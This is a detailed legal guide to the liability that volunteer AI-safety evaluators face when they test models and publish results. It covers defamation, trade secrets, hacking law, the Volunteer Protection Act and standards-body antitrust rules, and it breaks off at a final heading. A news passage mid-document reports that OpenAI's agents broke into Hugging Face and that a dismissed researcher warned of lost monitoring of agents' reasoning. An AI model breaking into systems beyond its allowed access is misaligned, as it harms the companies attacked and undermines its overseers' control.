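Statements of opinion are legally safer than statements of fact, but starting a sentence with "in our opinion" does not make it an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court said in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that an opinion can imply a fact, and that the author can be liable if the implied fact is false. The practical test is whether evidence could prove the statement wrong. Evidence could disprove "The model answered 40 of 200 questions dangerously," so that is a statement of fact. "We would not use this model in a hospital" counts as an opinion,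 provided that the report gives the true facts behind it.

In ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, the drug maker ONY sued its competitor Cornerstone and the researchers whose journal article had found ONY's product inferior. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the suit in 2013. It held that conclusions on a question scientists still dispute could not support a false advertising claim if the article described its data and methods accurately and the data were not fraudulent. The ruling protects people who disclose how they reached a result, including any weaknesses they know of.

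Test reports should therefore describe what the testers did and observed, and label any judgment as a judgment.

| Wording that invites a claim | Safer wording |
|---|---|
| The model gave dangerous answers to 40 of the 200 questions. | Version 2 of our scoring code marked 40 of the 200 answers as dangerous. We publish the code and the answers. |
| The model is unsafe. | In the panel's judgment, these results make the model unsuitable for unsupervised use in hospitals. |
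| The developer ignored the problem. | We sent the developer the results on 3 March and had received no reply by 17 March. |
| Model X is more dangerous than model Y. | Model X failed 40 questions and model Y failed 22, with the same questions and settings, in March. |

The first change matters most in the invented case. If A's code counted some refusals as dangerous answers, the sentence on the left is false, but the one on the right is still true. That wording would give little protection if A had known about the error when the nonprofit published, because a literally true sentence can still mislead. C would be a more direct target of a defamation claim than A, because C's panel declared that the model had failed, whereas A wrote code.

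Small differences in wording can lead to years of litigation. In 1970 Consumer Reports published a review of a Bose loudspeaker, which said that the sound of instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. At the trial, an engineer who had worked on the review testified that the phrase meant along the wall between the speakers. The judge did not believe him and found the statement false and malicious. The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in 1984 because choosing an inaccurate phrase was not proof of actual malice. The engineer was not a defendant, but much of the case concerned his choice of words.

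### The exposure-limit suits

The closest precedent for a dispute over AI safety thresholds comes from exposure limits for workplace chemicals. Committees of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private body, publish "threshold limit values", the concentrations in air that they think most workers can breathe daily without harm. A manufacturer may believe that a limit is too low and makes its chemical look more dangerous than it is.

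In 2004 the International Brominated Solvents Association and Aerosafe Products sued ACGIH and two federal departments to stop ACGIH from setting a limit for a solvent. They argued that ACGIH was really a government advisory committee and so had to follow the government's procedures, according to EHS Today's *Judge Upholds Right of ACGIH to Publish TLVs* (2004). The National Mining Association and a glass manufacturer were also plaintiffs, and the dispute extended to limits for copper, silica and diesel particles.

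ACGIH eventually won the lawsuit. The judge dismissed three of the four counts in March 2005. The fourth, under a Georgia statute on deceptive trade practices, alleged that the limits were false because credible science did not support them. EHS Today's *Judge Rules in Favor of ACGIH in TLV Lawsuit* (2008) reports that the judge dismissed that count in May 2008, more than three years after the lawsuit began. The judge's reasons may depend on the wording of the Georgia statute, so they are worth reading before relying on the ruling.

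Chajet, the industry's representative, complained in EHS Today's *Industry Groups Fighting ACGIH 'Very Satisfied' With TLV Decision* that ACGIH kept secret who wrote and reviewed its limits. Secrecy makes it harder to name a volunteer in a lawsuit, but opponents can also attack the secrecy itself. A body that publishes its methods and its answers to comments, and attributes the result to the whole committee, gets most of the protection without inviting that complaint.

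ACGIH's experience is a better guide for a committee choosing a general safety threshold than for a panel that fails one model. Many companies sell copper, so a low limit for copper does not single one of them out. An AI test result identifies a product and its developer, which makes a defamation or disparagement claim much easier to bring.

### Early dismissal, and its gaps

Lawyers call a lawsuit meant to silence critics a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Most American states now have an anti-SLAPP law that lets a defendant ask for dismissal near the start. Details vary, but California's statute is a common model and works like this:

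1. The defendant shows that the claim arises from speech or similar activity on a public issue. A published AI safety test probably qualifies.
2. The judge normally pauses the exchange of evidence, which is often the most expensive stage of a lawsuit.
3. The company has to produce enough evidence to show that it could win.
4. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and orders the company to pay the defendant's legal fees.

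For a volunteer, the fee rule may be worth more than the early dismissal, since winning defendants otherwise bear their own legal costs.

In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it, over how the group had collected data. X's claims included breach of its terms of service but not defamation. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, using the state's anti-SLAPP law, and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed, so anyone relying on this ruling should check its later history.

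Also in 2023, X sued another critic, Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas over an article, and named the reporter who wrote it as a defendant. X's claims included business disparagement, and it alleged that the reporter had set up test accounts to produce unrepresentative results. An AI developer could easily make the same complaint about a test author. The federal appeals court that covers Texas had already ruled that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court, and in 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

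A claimant can avoid state anti-SLAPP laws by choosing where to sue, because some states have no such law or only a narrow one, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether federal courts must apply them. There is no federal equivalent, so the state laws do not help against federal claims such as antitrust. California's law also excludes some statements that a business makes about a competitor's product to promote its own, so B's employer might not be protected if it used the test result in its advertising. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits with a cross-border element, and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law.

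### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Testers who see unpublished information about a model can face two separate claims. For breach of contract, the developer must show that the volunteer was bound by a promise, broke it and caused a loss. For misuse of a trade secret, the developer must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the volunteer obtained, used or disclosed it improperly. People who never signed anything can still be liable for misusing a trade secret if they knew, or should have known, that whoever told them the secret was breaking a promise.

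It is worth checking who signed the contract. If only the evaluation body signed, a contract claim will normally be against the body. If each tester signed at the developer's request, the developer can sue each of them for breach of contract.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, and disputed the methods. When NSS then decided to include Falcon in a public report, CrowdStrike asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in February 2017 to block publication. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reports that the judge rejected the contract arguments. He also rejected the trade-secret claim, calling it "tenuous at best", because NSS had tested the product from the outside and the results would not reveal how it worked.

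NSS published its report after the court refused to block it, but the lawsuit continued. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS and CrowdStrike settled confidentially in 2019 and that NSS retracted its results.

Black-box testing, which observes only a product's outputs, gives an evaluator a good defence to a trade-secret claim. In 2026 some AI evaluators began working with much more than outputs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, examine its internal records. CNBC (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor worked on the resulting report, and that METR took no payment from OpenAI.

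In September Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI followed. Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and said it would pay for the work itself. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

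Anyone asked to join such a team should look for a few terms in the contract:

- a definition of confidential information that does not cover everything the tester sees;
- a right to publish, with a fixed period for the developer to check for trade secrets, but no veto over conclusions;
- a written channel for receiving information, so that nobody later has to reconstruct who was allowed to share what;
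- an exception for reports to regulators. Federal law already protects confidential reports of suspected crimes or other violations to government officials or a lawyer, but it does not cover a leak to a journalist;
- a statement of who is bound, and whether the developer can sue individuals.

Payment also affects these negotiations. An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees may find it harder to insist on the right to publish.

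### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, wrote that OpenAI had told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

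Wang gave a different account of her own case. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She also wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get that access removed. All three regarded the stated reasons as pretexts. Korbak believed he was dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

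OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

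None of the three was a volunteer, and their dispute was about their jobs, not damages, but it still matters to volunteers who send or receive such messages. An engineer like B, who works for a developer and helps an outside body in the evenings, could lose a job over a message that never leads to a lawsuit. If the engineer had no permission to share the information, the developer could accuse the recipient of misusing a trade secret, or subpoena the messages without suing them. A written list of who may share what would help both people.

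### Unauthorised access and terms of use

Many independent testers have no contract with the developer beyond the terms they accepted when they opened an account. Those terms often forbid attempts to get around safety measures, which testers may need to make. A developer can close the account, sue for breach of the terms, or bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking.

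To win the hacking claim, the developer has to prove that the tester entered a computer, or an off-limits part of it, without permission and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the hacking statute, ruling that someone who is allowed to see information does not break it merely by having a bad reason for looking. A tester who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through an ordinary account therefore has a good defence to the hacking claim, though not necessarily to the contract claim. The company hiQ, which scraped public pages from LinkedIn, did well on the hacking claim in the appeals court, but in 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment for breaking LinkedIn's terms.

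The risk rises if a tester opens a new account after a ban, borrows someone else's login, or obtains the product under false pretences. CrowdStrike accused NSS of the last of these. After CrowdStrike refused to take part in the public test, NSS obtained Falcon through a reseller in what CrowdStrike called a "sham transaction", according to Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat*. An AI evaluator who gets access through a friendly customer of the developer would face the same accusation, and the customer might breach its own contract.

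*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal, since a suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. The paper suggests that independent parties, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, so that developers could not favour friendly researchers.

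By 2024 several AI developers had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws responsibly, and OpenAI had extended its promise to some academic research on model safety. A promise about security flaws may not cover a test of whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in autumn 2026 was for chosen organisations working under contract, so it does not protect an academic who tests a model from home. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the hacking statute, but the policy does not stop a company from suing.

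A safe harbour also protects only the testing it describes, and it binds only the developer that wrote it, not the cloud provider that hosts the model or a customer whose data appear in the model's answers. Developers can usually change their published policies, so a tester should save a dated copy before starting and ask for written permission if the planned test falls outside the policy. The request should name everyone who will run the test, because permission given to the nonprofit may not clearly cover its volunteers.

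## What United States statutes protect, tested volunteer by volunteer

The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 applies no matter who brings the claim, unlike a developer's safe harbour. The U.S. Code's *Volunteer Protection* (2020) gives the current text, which has five sections. A 2018 amendment about volunteer pilots relettered several subsections, so citations in older cases and articles may not match the current lettering.

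Volunteers are not liable for harm they cause while acting for an organisation if they meet all these conditions:

1. The organisation is a government body or a qualifying nonprofit.
2. The volunteer receives no more than $500 a year beyond expenses.
3. The volunteer was acting within the scope of their responsibilities there.
4. The volunteer held any licence that was "appropriate or required" for the activity.
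5. The harm did not result from gross negligence or anything worse.
6. The harm did not result from driving a vehicle that needs a licence or insurance, which could matter on the way to a meeting.

"Harm" includes economic and nonphysical losses, so the Act can apply to a developer's lost sales as well as to a broken neck.

### The organisation

Every charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code qualifies under the Volunteer Protection Act, unless it engages in hate crimes. Other nonprofits must exist for public benefit and operate primarily for charitable, civic, educational, religious, welfare or health purposes. Bartels, a lawyer, writes in a survey of the cases, *The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997*, that charitable trusts and unincorporated associations can also qualify. That may help academics who build a benchmark together without forming a corporation. The Act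 does not protect someone who tests models unpaid for a for-profit company.

Trade associations are a harder case. They usually fall under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. A league exists to promote its members' common interests, and a claimant could argue that this is not primarily a civic or educational purpose.

In its report on the House bill, *Volunteer Protection Act of 1997* (1997), the House Judiciary Committee wrote that it intended the definition to include trade and professional associations exempt under section 501(c)(6), and Congress enacted that definition unchanged. Johansen (1998) wrote more cautiously in *New Legal Protection for Volunteers* that a trade organisation "might" qualify. Her caution still makes sense, since many judges now give committee reports little weight when the statute's words point elsewhere. An industry consortium that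 publishes free safety tests has a good argument that it qualifies, but one that mainly promotes its members' products has a poor argument, whatever the committee intended.

### The $500 limit

The definition of "volunteer" excludes anyone who receives compensation, or another thing of value in its place, "in excess of $500 per year". Reasonable payment for expenses actually incurred does not count as compensation.

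Lawyers disagree about what the $500 allowance covers. Bartels reads the statute as forbidding any pay and applies the allowance only to other benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Volunteer Protection Act of 1997* (1997), a briefing for members of Congress, applies it to pay as well. The layout of the statute supports the briefing's reading, because the $500 limit stands on a separate line after both items. A volunteer who accepts a $300 honorarium therefore probably keeps the Act's protection, though a cautious volunteer could decline it.

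Benefits count if they replace pay. Computing credits that A uses to run the nonprofit's test are a cost of the work, but $2,000 in credits that A can use for unrelated research look much more like a fee.

C's $5,000 stipend is far over the limit. The result might change if the money were an allowance for expenses. If C had spent $4,700 on travel and could prove it, only the other $300 would count as pay. The nonprofit could reimburse next year's panel for expenses instead of paying a stipend, but that would not protect C for a verdict already given.

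B's protection is the most doubtful, and the question matters to many committee members. The definition does not specify who the pay must come from. Bartels paraphrases it as a ban on compensation from the nonprofit, which would protect B, but that limit isn't in the statute. The definition also can't exclude everyone with a salary, or almost nobody of working age could be a volunteer. The natural reading is that pay counts if someone gives it for the volunteer work. On that reading B's pay would count, because B's employer pays B for those hours.

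The nearest case is Collett v. Hamilton County, which a federal trial court in Ohio decided in 2019. According to Bartels, a woman served the county without pay, but she needed eight hours of that service a month to qualify for a paid private job in similar work. The court found that the job gave her a thing of value worth more than $500, so she was not a volunteer under the Act. B's employer pays for the committee hours directly, which looks worse for B than Collett's arrangement. But if B could leave the committee and keep the job, B's salary doesn't depend on the service as hers did.

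B would have some evidence that Congress had people like B in mind. The House Judiciary Committee heard a witness from ASME, whose committee members, like Hardin and James, often work for companies in the industry. Lindsay told IEEE's members in 2005 that the Act protects volunteers in standards bodies, and his slides made no exception for salaried people. Neither point changes the Act's definition of a volunteer, so B should assume that the Act offers no protection. Engineers who do committee work unpaid in the evenings, and whose employers don't require it, are in a better position.

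### Responsibilities and licences

The Act covers only what the volunteer was there to do. Johansen gives the example of someone who delivers meals to people at home and offers to mend a broken oven. The repair is outside the job, so the Act does not apply if it goes wrong.

Writing the scoring code is clearly part of A's job, but accusing the developer of dishonesty in an interview probably isn't, and neither is posting the verdict on a personal account before the nonprofit releases it. If nobody wrote down A's role, a dispute over what it included will depend on old emails. A one-paragraph role description avoids that, and it should state whether the volunteer may discuss the results publicly.

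The licence condition will rarely matter, since testing AI models does not generally require a licence. It could matter if C is a retired doctor with a lapsed licence who judged a model's medical answers. A claimant might argue that a current licence was "appropriate" even if no law required it, and C could reply that reviewing answers is not treating patients. The relevant licensing authority is the one in the state where the harm occurred, and a report published online could cause harm in almost any state.

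### Gross negligence and worse

Volunteers lose the protection if the harm came from willful or criminal misconduct, gross negligence, recklessness, or a "conscious, flagrant indifference" to the rights or safety of the person harmed. Gross negligence is the condition lawyers will argue about, and Johansen places it between ordinary inattention and conscious indifference. In her example, a man brings his gun to a school safety talk without checking it again because he is sure he emptied it last time. One cartridge is left, and the gun wounds a pupil.

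A's mistake could be ordinary carelessness or something more serious. If A checked the code on a sample of answers that happened to contain no refusals, that is ordinary carelessness. If A never tested it on an answer whose correct score was known, even though the report would name a company, a claimant would call that gross negligence. If the developer emailed A evidence of the error and A ignored it, the claimant would call A reckless and might well succeed.

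Johansen warns that claimants have a reason to allege gross negligence from the start, because a judge or jury often settles that question late. The cases are somewhat more encouraging for volunteers. Bartels reports that several federal trial courts dismissed such claims before the exchange of evidence where the volunteer swore to the facts that brought them within the Act. A court in Alaska refused to accept a bare allegation that the volunteer had been reckless, but a court in Nevada accepted one.

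The exclusion also limits the Act's usefulness against defamation claims. A developer that counts as a public figure must prove actual malice, or its claim fails without the Act. If it does prove malice, the volunteer was at least reckless and the Act doesn't apply. The Act therefore helps mainly against smaller developers, which may only need to prove carelessness.

Even there, Johansen found it unclear whether the Act covers intentional torts, wrongs in which the person meant the act but not necessarily the harm. Her example is a volunteer hall monitor who grabs a running student and accidentally breaks her arm. Publishing a report is also a deliberate act, even if a falsehood in it was an honest mistake. The volunteer has a reasonable argument for protection, because the Act's exclusions don't include honest mistakes, but Johansen advises volunteers to assume they could be liable.

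### Federal claims such as antitrust

Courts disagree on whether the Act blocks claims under other federal statutes. In *Armendarez v. Glendale Youth Center, Inc* (2003), heard in the federal district court in Arizona, a former employee sued a youth centre and its board members individually for unpaid wages under federal law. The judge dismissed the claims against the volunteers. According to Bartels, the judge thought the Act's plain words covered "all liability whether rooted in tort or contract".

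A federal judge in Colorado reached the opposite result in 2013, holding that the Volunteer Protection Act does not protect volunteers from federal claims. A food company claimed that a charitable food bank had failed to pay about $26,000 for produce, and sued two of its officers under a federal statute on perishable goods. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Court Says Volunteer Protection Act Doesn’t Protect from Federal Law Claims*, the judge reasoned that the Act expressly overrides inconsistent state laws but does not mention overriding federal ones, that the House report described problems only with state laws, and that courts are reluctant to find that one federal statute limits another without saying so.

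Nonprofit Issues argues that the Colorado judge was wrong, because the Act's exceptions for some violations of federal law, such as civil rights law, would make little sense if the Act never applied to federal claims. That argument is good but not conclusive, since the exceptions could also apply to state-law claims about the same misconduct. As of early 2020, Bartels had found no later decision that followed the Colorado ruling.

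Neither ruling binds other courts. A volunteer in an antitrust case would also face the Supreme Court's long-standing unwillingness to imply exceptions to the antitrust laws. Even if the Act applied, a judge might call an agreement to restrain trade willful misconduct because it is deliberate. It would be unwise to join a committee on the assumption that the Act blocks an antitrust suit.

The Act also does not protect volunteers who disobey a court order. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ordered an anti-whaling nonprofit and its volunteer directors to stop interfering with whaling ships. The directors approved a transfer of the group's assets to a foreign affiliate, which continued the interference. In 2014 the court held that the Act did not prevent it from finding them in contempt. Bartels calls this the only appeals court decision on the merits of a defence under the Act.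 The same could happen in AI evaluation if a developer persuaded a judge to block a report, as CrowdStrike tried to do to NSS Labs, and a volunteer board member then passed the report to a friendly group overseas. That board member would personally risk being held in contempt.

### Limits on damages

A volunteer who fails one of the conditions on conduct, for instance through gross negligence, still has some protection against punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the claimant. To win them, the claimant must show willful or criminal misconduct or conscious, flagrant indifference by clear and convincing evidence. The Congressional Research Service points out that a volunteer whose conduct was no worse than grossly negligent or reckless can owe compensation but not punitive damages.

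In many states, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant under a rule called joint and several liability. The Act separately limits a volunteer's liability for noneconomic losses, such as pain, distress and injury to reputation, to the volunteer's own share.

Suppose the worker who mixed the cleaning chemicals wins $1 million, $400,000 for lost wages and medical bills and $600,000 for pain. The jury finds A grossly negligent and 10 per cent responsible, and the nonprofit has no money. A owes $60,000 of the $600,000. The Act does not limit A's liability for the $400,000, so in a state with joint and several liability A could owe all of that too, for a total of $460,000.

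The developer's claim for a cancelled contract is entirely economic, so this rule would do almost nothing for A there.

A volunteer loses every protection in the Act, including the limits on damages, for crimes of violence, international terrorism or sexual offences that led to a conviction, and for hate crimes, violations of civil rights law, or misconduct under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Civil rights violations are the most likely of these to arise on a committee, for example if a chair excluded someone because of their race.

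### A suit by the organisation itself

The Act does not affect the organisation's own liability, so the developer can still collect from the nonprofit for A's mistake. It also does not affect a suit by the organisation against its own volunteer, so after paying the developer, the nonprofit could in principle sue A to get the money back.

Johansen thinks organisations will usually avoid suing their volunteers, because doing so would frighten off the others. But Nonprofit Issues' *Volunteer not protected against intentional acts* reports that a Maryland volunteer had to pay her organisation $8,000 in damages and $21,000 in legal fees for wrongfully filing corporate documents in its name. Her claim of immunity under the federal Act and state law failed.

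The fear of losing volunteers also disappears if the organisation becomes insolvent, as the pool institute did. A bankruptcy trustee takes over its legal claims, including any against volunteers, and has a duty to raise money for its creditors. A volunteer can ask the organisation to waive, in writing, any claim against them for ordinary negligence. The organisation can easily agree to this while everyone is on good terms.

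### What states can take away and add

A state can opt out of the Act, but only for suits in its own courts where every party is a citizen of that state. The opt-out would therefore not cover a suit involving a developer from another state, and Johansen presumes the same of a suit against both the volunteer and a national organisation. To opt out, the legislature has to pass a separate statute that cites the Act, gives a starting date and contains nothing else.

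States can also attach conditions without opting out. A state may:

- require the organisation to train its volunteers or follow other risk-management procedures;
- make the organisation liable for its volunteers as an employer is for its employees;
- withdraw the protection when a state or local official brings the suit;
- grant the protection only if the organisation has insurance, or some other secure way to pay victims.

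The last two could surprise an AI evaluator. A state attorney general might be able to sue a volunteer even when a private company could not, and in some states a volunteer could lose protection because the nonprofit let its insurance lapse.

State law can also give volunteers more protection than the Act does, and volunteers may then use whichever law protects them more. Connecticut protects directors, officers and trustees of charities for good-faith policy decisions, and Bartels reports that this protection covers even gross negligence. In a 2013 case, a visitor broke his wrist on a night hike and sued the charity's volunteer president, who had planned the hike with the guides. The state appeals court ruled that the Connecticut statute protected her. If he had also sued the volunteer guides, they could have relied only on the federal Act, which does not cover gross negligence.

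Test authors and panel judges are in the same position as the guides. A board member who votes to publish a result may have the stronger state protection for the vote, but not for any scoring code they wrote. Montana's statute likewise has no exception for gross negligence, while Nebraska adopted the federal protection as state law.

Some state statutes add almost no protection. Johansen describes a North Carolina law that protected charity volunteers only if their services were "reasonable under the circumstances". Volunteers who met that condition had not been negligent and would have won without the statute.

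Counts of these laws are old and inconsistent. In 1997 the majority on the House Judiciary Committee wrote that about half the states protected volunteers who were not officers or directors. The dissenting members cited a 1996 survey that found 38 states limiting volunteers' liability for simple negligence. Volunteers need to read the current statute in their own state, and preferably also the one in the likely claimant's state.

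C has the most to gain from doing so, because a state may define a volunteer differently. A state law that allows a modest stipend, or that protects paid and unpaid panel members alike, would help C where the federal Act does not.

### Standards bodies and triple damages

Congress dealt with antitrust claims against standards bodies separately, in the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*. The Act covers organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It protects writing, revising and interpreting a voluntary consensus standard, and using the standard to check whether products conform. It does not protect fixing prices, dividing markets, or exchanging sales and price information that the work does not reasonably require.

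A qualifying body gets two main benefits. Judges must weigh the good and bad effects of its standards work on competition instead of condemning the work automatically. The body can also limit a successful claimant to its actual loss instead of three times that amount, but only if the body has filed a notice with the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The notice must include the body's name, its main address and documents showing the nature and scope of the work.

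The deadline for filing notice is 90 days after the work begins. Bodies with projects already under way when the 2004 Act passed had until 20 September of that year, according to a note by the law firm Venable (2004). A body can file again to cover new work that its first notice didn't describe. An old organisation that has recently started an AI committee should check what its notice covers.

Interpreting a standard is a protected activity. A body that had filed in time and sent something like the boiler letter today would therefore owe only the actual loss, plus interest and the claimant's legal fees.

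Volunteers get much less from the Act. Its definition of a standards body expressly excludes "the parties participating" in the body. Another subsection denies the damages limit to anyone who takes part directly, is not a full-time employee of the body, and is in, or works for, a business likely to benefit from the standard. Under the Act's last section, participants keep whatever antitrust treatment they had before.

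The findings at the start of the Act make it fairly clear why Congress limited damages for standards bodies but not for participants. Congress thought that standards bodies do not benefit from antitrust violations, and that claimants sue them even when the claims have little chance of success. But participants can benefit from violations, and in the boiler and conduit cases, limiting the damages they owed would have helped the companies that planned the abuse.

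The rule is harder to justify for participants with nothing to gain. The subsection on damages excludes only those with a business interest, so an unpaid academic might argue that everyone else gets the benefit, since otherwise there would have been no need to exclude anyone. But the damages limit applies to work by a standards body "against which such claim is made", so it seems to protect only the body, and relying on the academic's argument would be risky.

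Many evaluation bodies won't qualify. The nonprofit in the invented case let a small committee choose a pass mark, and nothing suggests it balanced interests or heard appeals. It would probably face triple damages along with everyone else.

### The three volunteers

The table applies both statutes to A, B and C, assuming that the nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) charity, that each acted within their role, and that no state statute adds anything.

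| Claim or rule | A: unpaid academic | B: engineer on an employer's salary | C: specialist with a $5,000 stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law claim for ordinary negligence | Protected. Fairly certain. | Probably not protected. Uncertain: the closest case is a single trial court ruling on different facts. | Not protected. Nearly certain, unless most of the stipend covered real expenses. |
| Claim that proves gross negligence, recklessness or a knowing falsehood | Not protected. Certain. | Not protected. Certain. | Not protected. Certain. |
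| Federal antitrust claim | Probably not protected. Courts disagree about federal claims. | Almost certainly not protected. | Not protected. Nearly certain. |
| Limits on punitive and noneconomic damages | Apply. Fairly certain. | Apply only if B counts as a volunteer, which is doubtful. | Do not apply. Nearly certain. |
| Relief from triple damages under the 2004 Act | Probably none, though A has an argument if the body qualifies. | None. Certain, because B's employer sells a competing model. | Probably none, for the same reasons as A. |
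| Suit by the nonprofit itself | Not protected. Certain. | Not protected. Certain. | Not protected. Certain. |

The developer's current complaint is mostly about carelessness. A has a good chance of getting the claim dismissed. C, the most obvious target, has no federal protection because of a sum that is small next to the $2 million claim. B probably has none either.

If the nonprofit were a trade association, A's protection against a negligence claim would drop from fairly certain to probable.

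### No lawyer, and no bar to a lawsuit

None of this stops a claimant from suing. Johansen calls it misleading to say that the Volunteer Protection Act protects volunteers from being sued, because a court still has to decide whether it applies. Bartels warns that the volunteer must raise the Act in the formal answer to the complaint, even if neither the volunteer nor the lawyer had heard of it. Otherwise the volunteer loses the immunity and can rely only on the Act's stricter standard of proof at trial. In federal court the answer is normally due 21 days after the claimant delivers the complaint.

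The Volunteer Protection Act has no rule on legal fees, so A could win under it and still have to pay a lawyer. The 2004 Act lets a standards body recover its costs when it defeats a frivolous antitrust claim, but this rule excludes participants like B whose employers stand to benefit from the standard. All three volunteers need someone else to pay for their defence, and they need the money before a judge considers either statute.

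## Volunteers appointed by a state, the European Union or the United Nations

A government that appoints a volunteer can provide a lawyer from the first day and someone able to pay a judgment, both of which A, B and C lack. Some governments also become the defendant in the volunteer's place. This protection usually depends on whether the volunteer counts as one of the government's own people, which governments often leave unsettled when they appoint outside experts.

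### How the United States takes an employee's place

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the careless acts of its employees. In 1988 Congress amended it, through a law known as the Westfall Act, so that claimants can no longer choose to sue the employee instead. It works like this:

1. The claimant sues the employee, often in a state court, and the employee gives the papers to their agency.
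2. The Attorney General, or a Justice Department lawyer acting for them, decides whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job.
3. If so, the United States becomes the defendant, the case moves to federal court, and the employee drops out.
4. The claimant now has to follow the rules for suing the government. These include filing a claim with the agency first, normally within two years. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

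If the Attorney General refuses to certify that the employee was doing their job, the employee can ask the judge to decide.

The Tort Claims Act doesn't let people sue the government for libel, slander, misrepresentation or interference with contracts, or over decisions that involve a policy judgment. In United States v. Smith (1991), the Supreme Court held that the employee stays protected even if one of these exclusions leaves the claimant without compensation. If A, B and C had judged the model as federal employees, the developer's defamation claim would become a claim against the United States, and the judge would dismiss it.

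The employee can still be sued for breaching the Constitution, or under federal statutes that authorise suits against individuals, which probably include antitrust law. B would therefore still have to worry about the allegation that B's employer stood to gain from the failure.

The Tort Claims Act's definition of an employee includes some volunteers. It covers people acting for a federal agency in an official capacity, even temporarily, "whether with or without compensation", but not contractors.

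### The election boards

Congress did not rely on that definition alone when it created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002. The commission publishes voluntary guidelines for voting machines, and two boards review them. State and local election officials sit on the Standards Board. The Board of Advisors includes four science and technology professionals and people who represent voters. Under Title 52 of the U.S. Code, members of both boards get travel expenses but no pay.

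Section 20946 of that title applies the Tort Claims Act's procedures to both boards and their members, for anything they do in the course of the board's duties. It leaves members personally liable for:

- criminal acts;
- willful or malicious misconduct;
- acts for private gain;
- anything outside the scope of their service.

This protection is narrower than that of ordinary federal employees, who generally keep theirs even against a claim of deliberate wrongdoing if they were doing their job at the time. The exception for private gain would worry someone in B's position. If a board member worked for a voting-machine company and argued for a rule that helped the company sell machines, a claimant would say that the member had acted for gain, and the member would have to show that the argument was honest.

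The section also does not mention the Technical Guidelines Development Committee, which helps to draft the voting guidelines and whose work is most like writing an AI standard. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, chairs the committee, and its 14 other members include one representative each from IEEE and the American National Standards Institute. The members are also unpaid. Some of them sit on one of the two protected boards, but section 20946 covers only work for those boards. To be protected, IEEE's representative would have to argue that drafting guidelines for a federal commission is acting for an agency in an official capacity. That argument is reasonable, but board members, who only vote on the guidelines, don't need to make it.

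### Federal AI consortia and advisory committees

Congress does not appear to have passed anything like section 20946 for AI. In 2024 NIST set up an AI safety consortium of more than 200 organisations, which joined by signing a research agreement. An engineer sent by a member company works for that company, not for NIST, so the government would probably not step in as defendant. Research agreements of this kind can also require the member to cover some of the government's losses. The engineer should ask the employer for a copy of the agreement.

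Members of formal advisory committees have a better chance of coverage under the Tort Claims Act. Agencies usually appoint them as either "special government employees" or "representatives". Special government employees offer their own judgment for up to 130 days a year, with or without pay, and fit the Act's definition of a government employee well. Representatives speak for an outside interest, such as an industry or a trade union, so it is hard to say that they are acting for the agency, and they fit the definition badly.

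Special government employees have better cover, but they are also subject to federal criminal law on conflicts of interest, so an engineer with shares in an AI company may have to stay out of discussions that affect the company's value. The appointment letter should state the capacity in which a volunteer serves. If it does not, the volunteer should ask before the first meeting.

### California's working groups

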